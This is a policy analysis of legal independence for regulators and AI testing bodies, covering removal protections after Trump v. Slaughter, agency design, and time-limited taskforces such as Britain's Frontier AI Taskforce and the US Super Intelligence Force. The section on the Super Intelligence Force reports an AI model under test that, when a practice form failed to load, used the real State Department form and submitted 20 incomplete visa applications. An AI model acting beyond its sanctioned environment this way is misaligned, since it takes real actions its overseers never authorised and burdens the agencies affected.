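In April 2026, the Trump administration reversed Collin Burns's appointment as director of the American center within days, and no law protected him. The heads of many central banks, competition authorities and energy regulators have legal protection, usually with fixed terms and dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct. A government that grants this protection gives up power over its own agency, so researchers have had to explain why any government would grant it. Their explanations also help predict when a government might protect an AI body in this way.

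### Making promises believable

A government can make its promises more credible by handing decisions to officials whom it cannot instruct or easily dismiss. Political scientists call this a credible commitment. Suppose a government opens a state telephone monopoly to competition and promises newcomers fair treatment, but keeps the decisions for itself. Once a newcomer has spent heavily on a network that it cannot move, the government can gain by favouring the old monopolist, which it may still own. Investors foresee this, so they stay away even if the government was sincere. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977.

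If governments create independent agencies to gain credibility, the agencies should be most independent where governments most need private investors. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reported this pattern in Western Europe, where energy, telecoms and finance regulators had more legal independence than food safety and environmental regulators.

It is less clear that the commitment has the promised effects. Inflation tends to be lower where central banks are more independent, but *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) noted that this result depends on which countries and years researchers include. *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (LSE, 2015) reported that the independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation.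 *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) found that legally independent competition authorities in 30 OECD countries did better work. The two findings are compatible, because a competition authority can do good work without changing something as large as a country's inflation rate.

AI testing involves a similar promise. Companies show unreleased models to the American center by choice, so they have to trust officials to use the findings as agreed. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, another developer could reasonably wonder what cooperating might lead to. An independent center could make firmer promises about its own conduct, but not on the department's behalf.

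Credibility explains how independent agencies are better than it explains why there are so many of them. Gilardi and Maggetti described how governments became more likely to create independent agencies as others did so, until in some fields a minister needed a special reason not to. The AI institutes spread through similar copying, but the British model they copied was a unit within a ministry rather than an independent agency.

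### Protecting an agency from the next government

The American political scientist Terry Moe argued in essays published in 1989 and 1990 that the people who design an agency are fighting over policy, and care about effective administration only so far as it serves their aims. A party in power could keep an agency under direct control, but its opponents will inherit that control if they win the next election. So a party that expects to lose office has a reason to put the agency beyond any government's control, including its own. It writes detailed instructions into the statute, gives the agency's leaders long terms and limits ministers' right to intervene.

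Insulating an agency makes sense for a party that is likely enough to lose office. Suppose that control of an agency is worth 10 a year to a party in office and nothing to a party out of office. An insulated agency is worth 6 a year to the party that designed it, whoever governs, because it keeps to the party's original aims but does not respond to its later wishes. If the chance of losing office is p, control is worth 10 × (1 − p) a year on average, so insulation is the better choice once p exceeds 40 per cent. A party with a 20 per cent chance of losing would keep control, which is worth 8, while a party with a 60 per cent chance would insulate the agency, because control is then worth only 4.

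The calculation assumes that the next government cannot undo the insulation. If it had an even chance of doing so, an insulated agency would be worth only 3 to the party once out of office, and the threshold would rise to about 57 per cent. If the next government were certain to succeed, insulation would never be worthwhile.

British governments are closer to that last case than American ones. Ennser-Jedenastik pointed out that in a parliamentary system the governing majority can change an agency's status at any time by passing a law. A British minister who wanted to protect the AI Security Institute from a hostile successor would therefore gain less from a statute than an American legislator would, though repealing it would still take time and attract publicity.

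The European evidence broadly fits Moe's argument. Gilardi (2005) examined regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors, and found that agencies had more legal independence where governments were at greater risk of being replaced by a coalition with different preferences. The effect reversed when the risk was very high, perhaps because a government that expects to return soon has less reason to fear losing office. Hanretty and Koop reanalysed 106 of these cases with a better measure of independence in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, and found that independence rose with the risk, without the reversal. Agencies also had less legal independence in countries with more veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose consent is needed to change policy. Policy is already hard to reverse in those countries, so insulating an agency adds less.

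Moe's second argument is that opponents who cannot defeat an agency can often demand a say in its design, because a bill in the United States usually needs the support of both houses of Congress and the president. These opponents have no reason to want the agency to work well, so they ask for divided authority, burdensome procedures and plenty of opportunities to appeal. In one of Moe's cases, the workplace safety law of 1970, Congress put the new inspectorate in the Labor Department, its research institute in the health department and appeals in a separate commission. Each decision had a plausible justification, but together they made enforcement slower and easier to contest.

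The low spending ceiling in the House Science Committee's bill for the American center came from a House procedural rule. The bill also gives the center no compulsory powers, but a weak design can result from caution or haste as well as from sabotage.

### Controlling an agency through its procedures

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 and 1989 that legislators can use administrative procedures to influence an agency they cannot supervise every day. Legislators often do not know what the right decision will be in five years, but they know whose interests they want officials to consider. So they specify whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must produce and how much notice it must give before it acts.

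Such rules let interested groups learn of a decision early enough to complain to legislators before it becomes final, so legislators need not monitor the agency themselves. The rules also favour groups with the resources to use them. If Congress required an AI testing body to publish draft test methods and answer every comment, large developers could send detailed replies from teams of specialists, while a consumer group might be able to send only a short letter. Industry can also influence public bodies in other ways, but this one is lawful and built into the agency's design.

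Procedures matter for independence because they bind whoever runs the agency. A minister who can dismiss the director at will still has to obey a law on how the agency reaches its decisions. Such laws have become more important in the United States since June 2026, when the Supreme Court took away much of Congress's power to protect directors from dismissal.

### How researchers score legal independence

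Gilardi built the independence index that most European studies use. It gives equal weight to five areas: the agency's head, its board, its relations with elected politicians, its finances and organisation, and its powers. On reappointment, an agency scores 1 if its head cannot be reappointed, 0.5 if the head can serve a second term and 0 if there is no limit. Overall, the median regulator scored below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy.

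Those country scores should make anyone cautious about equating legal independence with the real thing, since few people regard German regulators as unusually subservient.

Hanretty and Koop raised more technical objections to the index. It treated an agency's powers as part of its independence, although an agency with few powers can still use them freely. It counted a statute's silence on a point as a sign of dependence, although legislators may have thought the point too obvious to write down. It weighted provisions equally because nobody knew the right weights.

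Hanretty and Koop surveyed regulators around the world, obtained data on 175 agencies and applied a method from educational testing. An examiner can tell which questions are informative by checking whether people who answer them correctly also do well on the rest of the exam. In the same way, Hanretty and Koop checked whether agencies with a particular protection also tended to have the others. Four items did not fit this pattern, among them the rules on who appoints the head and the board. Whether a minister or parliament makes the appointment was a poor predictor of an agency's other legal protections.

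Length of term and bans on holding other public offices were much more informative than the source of an agency's money, which got one of the lowest weights. The low weight means only that agencies with their own income do not consistently have other legal protections. Money may still matter for independence in practice.

American agencies need a different scale because many are neither ordinary departments nor classic independent commissions. In 2015 Jennifer Selin scored 321 federal agencies on about 50 legal features and found two separate dimensions, so an agency can score high on one and low on the other. The first is how far the law limits the president's choice of the agency's leaders, for instance through fixed terms or rules on party balance. The second is how far the law keeps politicians from reviewing the agency's policies before they take effect. The American AI center would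 score close to the bottom on both, since the administration can replace its director and has stopped it from publishing its assessments.

### Do legally independent agencies act independently?

Three studies of European regulators tested whether legal protection works, and they reached different answers.

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) rated how independent 16 agencies were in practice, using indicators such as how often staff moved between the agency and politics, how often officials and politicians met, and how much influence politicians had on the budget. He concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. When Gilardi and Maggetti later plotted the two against each other, legal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence, and the relationship was not statistically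 significant. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

Maggetti studied only 16 agencies, however, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used a cruder measure and a much larger sample. It collected the career dates of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries, then combined two signs of political control: short tenures, and departures within six months of a change of government. Agencies with more legal protection showed more independence in practice.

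Legal protection had a modest effect on agencies' actual independence. Two agencies that differed by a typical amount in legal protection tended to differ in actual independence by about a quarter of the typical amount. The rule of law, meaning how far a country's government and citizens respect its laws and courts, mattered more than twice as much. Hanretty and Koop illustrated this with the Greek financial regulator, whose entire board the government replaced after the 2004 election. To make the regulator as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have needed both Norway's level of respect for the law and one of the strongest agency statutes in the sample.

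Hanretty and Koop's result also depends on statistical adjustment. Before they accounted for the rule of law and other national differences, the correlation between legal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). One plausible reason is that countries where politicians often interfere write stronger protections into law, while countries with a tradition of restraint see no need for them. A comparison that ignored this would make effective statutes look useless. The result also weakened, and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards, when they extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months, so it supports the claim that statutes help, but not strongly.

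Ennser-Jedenastik traced the backgrounds of about 700 people appointed to lead more than 100 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted someone as linked to a governing party if, for example, they had belonged to it, stood for it in an election or worked for one of its politicians. Among the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least legal independence, 14 per cent had such links, compared with 35 per cent among the fifth whose agencies had the most.

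When he allowed for the agency's size and age, the type of post and differences between countries, the estimated chance that an appointee had links to the government still rose from 3 per cent at the least independent agencies to more than 25 per cent at the most independent. His explanation is that politicians who cannot give an agency instructions have more reason to choose a leader who will do what they want without being told.

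Much of the disagreement arises because Hanretty and Koop examined how agency leaders leave, while Ennser-Jedenastik examined how they are appointed. A law that makes dismissal difficult protects whoever holds the post, which also makes it more valuable to appoint an ally. In an earlier study, Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong legal protection helped executives with links to opposition parties keep their jobs. Legal protection can therefore both shield leaders from dismissal and encourage political appointments in the same agency.

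Appointing an ally also gives a government less control than giving orders does, because the appointee may become more independent in the job or outlast the government. Low turnover, which Hanretty and Koop used as a sign of independence, can also mean that a chief executive is pleasing every minister. They checked the 26 people in their data who had served at least 12 years and found little sign of subservience.

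Researchers also disagree about how common party appointments are. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European regulators were considerably insulated from party politics and early dismissal. Twenty years later, Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, described national politicians politicising the agencies they had created. The difference may be partly due to timing, because many of the agencies in the earlier study dated only from the 1990s and governments had had little time to regret creating them. Party appointments also vary by country. Half of the Austrian appointees in Ennser-Jedenastik's data had links to a governing party, compared with none in Denmark or Finland.

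These agencies regulate markets and have boards, budgets and legal powers that most AI institutes lack. The findings probably apply best to the choice of who leads an AI body. If Britain or the United States gave its AI director a protected seven-year term, ministers would have more reason to pick someone reliable at the start, so the appointment procedure would need as much care as the rules on dismissal. Respect for the law also varies over time within a country, which a comparison between countries cannot show, and the United States has recently tested its own protections.

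### How American presidents regained control of independent agencies

The US Constitution does not mention the dismissal of executive officials, apart from impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court decided that President Wilson could lawfully fire a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court reasoned that the president is responsible for carrying out the laws, so he must be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

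Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had not alleged any of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court and so was not executive. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

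The Court gradually undermined that reasoning. By 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as at least partly executive. That year, in *Morrison v. Olson*, it still upheld protection from removal for an independent counsel, a prosecutor with a limited task. But in 2010 it struck down an arrangement in which one protected body oversaw another. In *Seila Law* (2020) it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That left only two exceptions: expert commissions without substantial executive power, and junior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

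President Trump challenged both of Selin's dimensions within weeks of returning to office. His executive order of February 2025 dealt with the review of policy. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that the order directed agency heads to align their priorities with the administration's. It also made independent agencies' rules subject to the cost-benefit review that a White House office had long applied to other agencies. AEI thought the review might improve regulation, because independent agencies had often lagged in economic analysis. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also required federal employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law, which could affect an AI testing body even if the body never wrote a rule.

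The following month Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. He reasoned that these are all executive powers, so the president must be able to remove the people who use them.

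On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interpreted it as upholding the governors' protection against removal without cause, because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that in *Slaughter*, Roberts named the Federal Reserve, but not agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, as an example of an office that may lack executive power. An AI agency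 founded in the 2020s could not claim to continue the tradition of the early national banks, so the exception is unlikely to help it.

### Is independence undemocratic?

Roberts based his argument on democracy as well as constitutional history. Voters choose the president, who answers for what officials do. If a president cannot dismiss an official, voters cannot tell whom to blame for that official's mistakes and cannot remove the person responsible. Roberts also denied that independent agencies escape politics. He quoted Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, who wrote as a law professor in 2001 that protecting officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

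The dissenters, led by Justice Sotomayor, disputed the majority's history. They found a much wider range of early views on dismissal than the majority had acknowledged, and noted that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt. The majority answered that central banking has a special history, but that does not explain why democratic accountability matters less for interest rates than for consumer protection.

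Other replies do not depend on the Constitution. Congress is elected too, so an agency that listens to it is still under democratic control. Legislators can let elected politicians set the goals and delegate only the decisions about how to meet them, as Britain does with the Bank of England. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argued that independence gives businesses and consumers predictable rules, which shifting political priorities put at risk.

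Predictability is a weaker argument for independence in AI than in other fields, because the technology changes so quickly that a stable rule may soon be a bad one. A better argument is that an independent body can test AI models while elected politicians decide how to respond. If the body reports that a model can help people make a biological weapon, the president or prime minister still chooses what to do, and voters can judge that choice better if they trust the report. Protecting testers from political control therefore takes less power from elected politicians than protecting a regulator would. It still takes some, because officials who choose which risks to examine influence what governments worry about.

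Some scholars would welcome the party appointments that Ennser-Jedenastik found. He observed that they help elected governments carry out their programmes through a state with many separate agencies. That may be true for a ministry of transport, but an AI safety body has to produce credible evidence, and a director with obvious party links would make that evidence less credible even if the tests were impeccable.

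### What could still protect a new American AI agency?

Since *Slaughter*, the more power Congress gives an AI agency over companies, the less it can protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. An agency that could force developers to submit models, write binding safety rules or impose fines would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The draft Great American AI Act would have the American center license the organisations that audit AI models, which would probably count as executive power too.

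Congress might write a protection clause anyway and hope that the courts change their mind. This would be risky because in earlier cases the Supreme Court struck out the unlawful clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Legislators who had agreed to strong powers only because the agency would be independent could then get a powerful agency that isn't independent. Both the dissenters and Justice Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given existing agencies such broad authority without that independence.

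A body that only tests models and reports the results has a better claim to protection from removal. The justices accepted that some offices have no executive power, and mentioned work "of an investigative and informative nature" that assists Congress. They added that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. So Congress could create an AI testing office that served the legislature, as the Government Accountability Office does when it audits federal spending, and bar the president from removing its head.

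An office in the legislature would, however, be distant from the people who act on its results. It would have no power to restrict a model, and it would depend on executive agencies for much of the secret intelligence that serious tests of cyber and biological risks require. The British institute gained its influence by working closely with security agencies and the prime minister, which would be hard for a legislative office to do.

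The law is less certain for a unit inside a department, like the present center. Its director is probably at most an "inferior officer", whom a department head appoints and supervises. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of such officers, but did not decide in *Slaughter* whether Congress still may. A director who runs voluntary tests and makes no policy would fit that exception better than most officials, but managing a staff and choosing what to test might be too much authority to qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned that even ordinary civil servants' job protection may be open to question, because it rests largely on nineteenth-century rulings.

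Congress could also protect the center without limiting dismissal, by requiring the Senate to confirm its director. A president could still remove a director like Burns, but would then need the Senate's agreement to a permanent successor. Presidents often avoid Senate confirmation by leaving an acting official in charge for months, so Congress would have to limit acting appointments too.

It could instead put a board of several members in charge, and require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a large majority before the board acts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has a quorum rule. If the two main parties shared the seats, a large majority would need votes from both. But the Congressional Research Service noted that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. That would be a serious drawback for testers who, under Executive Order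 14409, may get no more than 30 days with a new model. A hostile president could also stop the board from acting by dismissing members until too few remained for a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in this way in early 2025.

Procedural duties avoid that problem because they do not depend on who holds the post. Congress could require the center to test certain models, record its methods and send the results to named committees by a fixed date. The president could replace the director but could not lawfully order the replacement to ignore those duties. Legislators would still have to notice a breach and be willing to act on it. A breach is easier to notice when the law sets a date than when it requires only regular reports.

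## What does a time-limited taskforce gain and lose?

A government that wants expertise within months often sets up a taskforce instead of waiting for the legislature to pass a statute. Britain set one up for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and another for AI in 2023, and the United States set one up for AI in October 2026. Each taskforce's leader answered directly to the head of government. So far, only the British AI taskforce has become a lasting institution.

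### How a taskforce gets its speed

A taskforce leader often comes from outside the civil service and can go straight to the prime minister or president when a department is slow. The taskforce gets its money before anyone has settled exactly what to buy, and the government may relax its normal rules on hiring and purchasing. The time limit helps with recruitment, since an investor or professor who would never join the civil service may agree to serve for six months.

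Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had most of these advantages. In May 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham to chair it for six months. She was a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, and she reported directly to him, although the taskforce was part of the business department.

A British department that wants to commit hundreds of millions of pounds normally writes a business case, which its own officials and then the Treasury examine in turn. That process could have slowed the vaccine taskforce badly. Instead, a panel of ministers from the departments concerned considered the proposals together, so the taskforce could sign contracts before trials had shown which vaccines worked. By the end of 2020 it had arranged to buy up to 357 million doses of seven candidates.

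An official judging each contract separately could reasonably have refused most of them, because most vaccine candidates fail. The purchases make sense only as a group. If seven candidates each have an independent one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or about 94 per cent.

Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, ahead of every other Western country, and gave the first injections six days later. Two House of Commons committees gave the taskforce much of the credit in their joint report, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021). But Oxford scientists had started on their vaccine before the taskforce existed, and the medicines regulator and the health service also moved fast.

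The taskforce was also supposed to prepare Britain for the next pandemic, and its short life did more damage to that work. Bingham left at the end of 2020, as planned, and her successor, Clive Dix, left the following spring. Dix later complained that ministers had ignored his plan for dealing with new variants. In 2022 an American company bought a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire funded largely with British public money. That November, Bingham told MPs that the government had dismantled or neglected much of what the taskforce had started.

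These are the founders' judgements of their successors, and ministers had some reason to spend less once the emergency had passed. The committees published their review a year before the taskforce closed, so their praise for its purchases does not extend to its closure. Still, Bingham had offered a plausible explanation in a lecture at Oxford in 2021, when she argued that the civil service had too few people with scientific or industrial experience and cared more about process than results. If she was right, the taskforce avoided these weaknesses by bringing in outsiders, but the civil service still had them when the outsiders left.

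### The Frontier AI Taskforce

The British government used the same approach for AI before it had decided what the new taskforce was for. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) described a plan for British models that would rival ChatGPT and might transform sectors including health care and education.

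By June the emphasis had moved to safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government promised him the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority". It had again chosen an investor who knew the industry, so it had to manage his financial interests. Among other measures, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

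According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), when Hogarth arrived, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. That researcher had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. By 30 October they had 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023).

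The taskforce itself reported those totals, and they are generous because they add up people's earlier careers rather than counting posts. Some of the experts were also on loan. The research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. Outside organisations such as ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, helped assess risks before the Bletchley summit. A taskforce that borrows people can start quickly, but it can also lose them quickly.

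The taskforce had to follow the usual rules, even though Hogarth called it a "start-up inside government". According to the same progress report, the department's most senior civil servant remained responsible for its spending, and the Treasury applied the same controls as elsewhere in the department. Appointees followed the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest and the standard rules on later employment.

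The taskforce probably owed its speed more to its funding, the prime minister's interest and the summit's fixed date than to legal exemptions. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, and its advisory board included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. A permanent unit with the same backing might have hired just as fast.

The taskforce added "Frontier" to its name in September 2023 to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, a little over six months after the taskforce was first announced.

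The UK government moved only part of the taskforce's work, the safety research and evaluations, to the institute. The taskforce's other tasks, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed in the department as policy work. The research team became the core of the institute, Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board carried on. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. It did not set a test for that need in the institute's founding paper, or name anyone to apply one.

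Leading AI companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, but the promise did not transfer automatically to the institute. The government had to ask the companies to extend it, and they could have used the move to a new body to bargain for narrower access.

The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report, after almost eight months of operation, that it had begun testing models before deployment. When the taskforce became the institute, it had a research team, partners and a set of demonstrations for the summit, but had announced no such tests. A reviewer who judged it then by what it had found in unreleased models might well have recommended closing it.

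Prime Minister Andy Burnham revived the model in 2026 with his AI Taskforce. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, was chief scientific adviser when the government set up the Vaccine Taskforce. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister. This lets the chair bypass officials, but it could also leave staff with conflicting instructions.

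### The American Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its other members.

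All four leaders run something else, so the Force resembles a committee more than it resembles either British taskforce. Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal work on AI. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Press reports on its launch and first meeting mention no staff or budget of its own.

The Force has 120 days to report, starting from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It therefore has until 12 February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The administration does not appear to have said whether the group will disband afterwards.

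At the first meeting, the leaders commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. They assigned Michael to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Citing a White House account, Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Force had already dealt with its first case. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the Force then told developers they must disclose incidents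 immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay, but announced no penalty. A company might comply anyway, because some of the Force's members run agencies with enforcement powers. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceptive practices.

The Force can get senior people to agree on deadlines. On 3 December its leaders and AI company executives set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord that the companies had signed in September, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. A testing unit inside NIST could hardly have summoned those executives.

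But the Force relies on permanent agencies for technical work. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents the day after its first meeting, and the Commerce Department manages the government's reviews of new models. Closing the Force would therefore eliminate little testing capacity, though someone would have to take over Michael's reporting system. The Force's recommendations are the bigger risk to the American center. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor suggested the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

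Curi also described rival camps within the administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. A short deadline can force a group with these divisions to compromise, or it can lead the group to write a report vague enough for everyone to sign.

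A president can quickly change the purpose of a body that a president created. The US Digital Service, which President Obama founded, brought experienced technologists into government for short, fixed terms. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump turned it into the home of his cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency, and many of its staff resigned or lost their jobs in the following months, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The project had an official end date of July 2026, but Kupor told Reuters in November 2025 that it no longer existed as a centralised body, so the end date did not guarantee that it would last until then.

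### What happened when laws set an end date

A sunset clause ends a body or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of these clauses hope legislators will use the deadline to examine whether the body should still exist.

American states have tried time limits for agencies on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under most of these laws, officials review agencies on a timetable, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, surveyed the results in 1982. States had ended about one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies reviewed, changed nearly a third and renewed almost half unchanged.

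One in five agencies was closed, but many of these were small boards that licensed a single occupation, and closing one saved little. Reviews also took up a good deal of legislators' and officials' time. Richard Kearney reported in *Public Administration Review* in 1990 that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

Texas kept its law and has a permanent commission to run the reviews. The state has abolished more than 40 agencies outright since the late 1970s and merged or transferred around 50 more. The commission itself estimates that its work has saved the state far more than it cost. The Texas experience suggests that reviews can be worthwhile when a legislature pays for competent reviewers and lets them recommend improvements as well as closure.

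An industry can use a review to protect a regulator it wants to keep. *The De-Licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers had recommended de-licensing more often, but practitioners, who benefit when a licence keeps out competitors, lobbied against it.

Industries can also use the renewal to weaken a regulator. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, founded in 1974, only temporary authorisation, which it had to renew every few years. The law that renewed it in 2000 also exempted most privately traded derivatives from its oversight. Congress made this change partly because large banks had lobbied for it and partly because senior financial officials had recommended it, and the renewal provided a bill to attach it to.

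Legal scholars drew opposite conclusions from cases like this after the 2008 financial crisis. Roberta Romano argued that legislators who act in a crisis know too little to write good permanent rules, so their laws should expire unless a later, better-informed legislature renews them. John Coffee replied that the public loses interest after a crisis but the industry does not, so the companies would be better organised when renewal came up. Both arguments apply to AI. Legislators know little about what models will do in five years, and a handful of rich developers would follow every renewal closely. But a renewal could also fall soon after a serious incident, when legislators wanted to strengthen the body.

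Renewal dates are also risky because politicians can block a body's renewal to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2017 a fight in the Texas legislature over other bills left the state's medical board facing expiry, and the governor called a special session to save it. The charter of the first Bank of the United States did lapse, in 1811, when renewal failed by a single vote in each chamber of Congress. War with Britain began the next year, the government struggled to borrow, and Congress founded a second bank in 1816.

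### When a temporary start is worth the risk

The strongest reason to start with a taskforce is that the founders may not know what they need. In April 2023 British ministers wanted a body to build models and spread their use. By November they had learned that testing was the part that needed a separate institution, so a statute passed in April might have locked the body into the wrong mission.

A simplified example shows how much that learning could be worth. Suppose a well-designed body produces 10 units of value a year, a badly designed one produces 4, and the founders have an even chance of choosing correctly. A permanent body that nobody can redesign then produces an average of 70 units over ten years. A taskforce with the same odds produces an average of 14 in its first two years. If the government then knows the right design and converts the taskforce to it, the remaining eight years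 produce 80, for a total of 94.

But the government may fail to make the taskforce permanent, because of neglect, an election or a blocked vote. The taskforce is the better choice only if the chance of failure is below 30 per cent. If a year's work would also be lost in the conversion, that threshold drops to 20 per cent. It drops further if the government can redesign a permanent body later, as British prime ministers easily can.

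Staff and companies both take the end date into account. A researcher who joins halfway through a one-year taskforce can count on only six months' work, and the best researchers will have the least trouble finding another job before it ends. A developer that dislikes the tests can delay and hope that the taskforce closes.

Founders can reduce these losses by settling the terms of conversion before hiring anyone. They could set a date for the decision and a default that applies if nobody makes one. Closure may be a sensible default for a licensing board, but a single one-year extension on the same budget is safer for an AI testing body, because a lapse would interrupt tests and break up a team that took months to recruit.

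An outside auditor could publish a review some months before that date, using questions the founders wrote at the start. Because British testing began late, the early questions should cover the team's ability and its access to models, and the later ones should cover whether developers or ministers acted on its findings.

The host department could employ the staff on contracts that outlast the taskforce, so that converting it into a new body would not end anyone's job. Agreements with AI companies should cover any successor body. Such terms would have spared the British government from asking for access again. The founders should decide who keeps the test methods, results and classified material if the taskforce closes.

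Limiting what lobbyists can gain from a renewal is harder. Legislators could agree in advance to vote on the renewal bill without amendments, much as Congress did after the Cold War with lists of military bases to close. A company could still campaign to end the body, but could not trade its support for an exemption. The rule would also stop legislators from correcting mistakes in the bill, so they would need to fix them in separate legislation. A later legislature could also drop the rule.

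## Does a statute make a body last longer?

A taskforce closes on its end date unless someone extends it. Most government bodies have no end date, and political scientists long assumed that such bodies hardly ever close. Herbert Kaufman tested this assumption in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed 175 units in American executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them were still there in 1973. On average, about 0.3 per cent closed each year.

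But Kaufman compared two snapshots fifty years apart. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appeared in neither, so he missed many short-lived agencies. He also left out agencies outside the departments.

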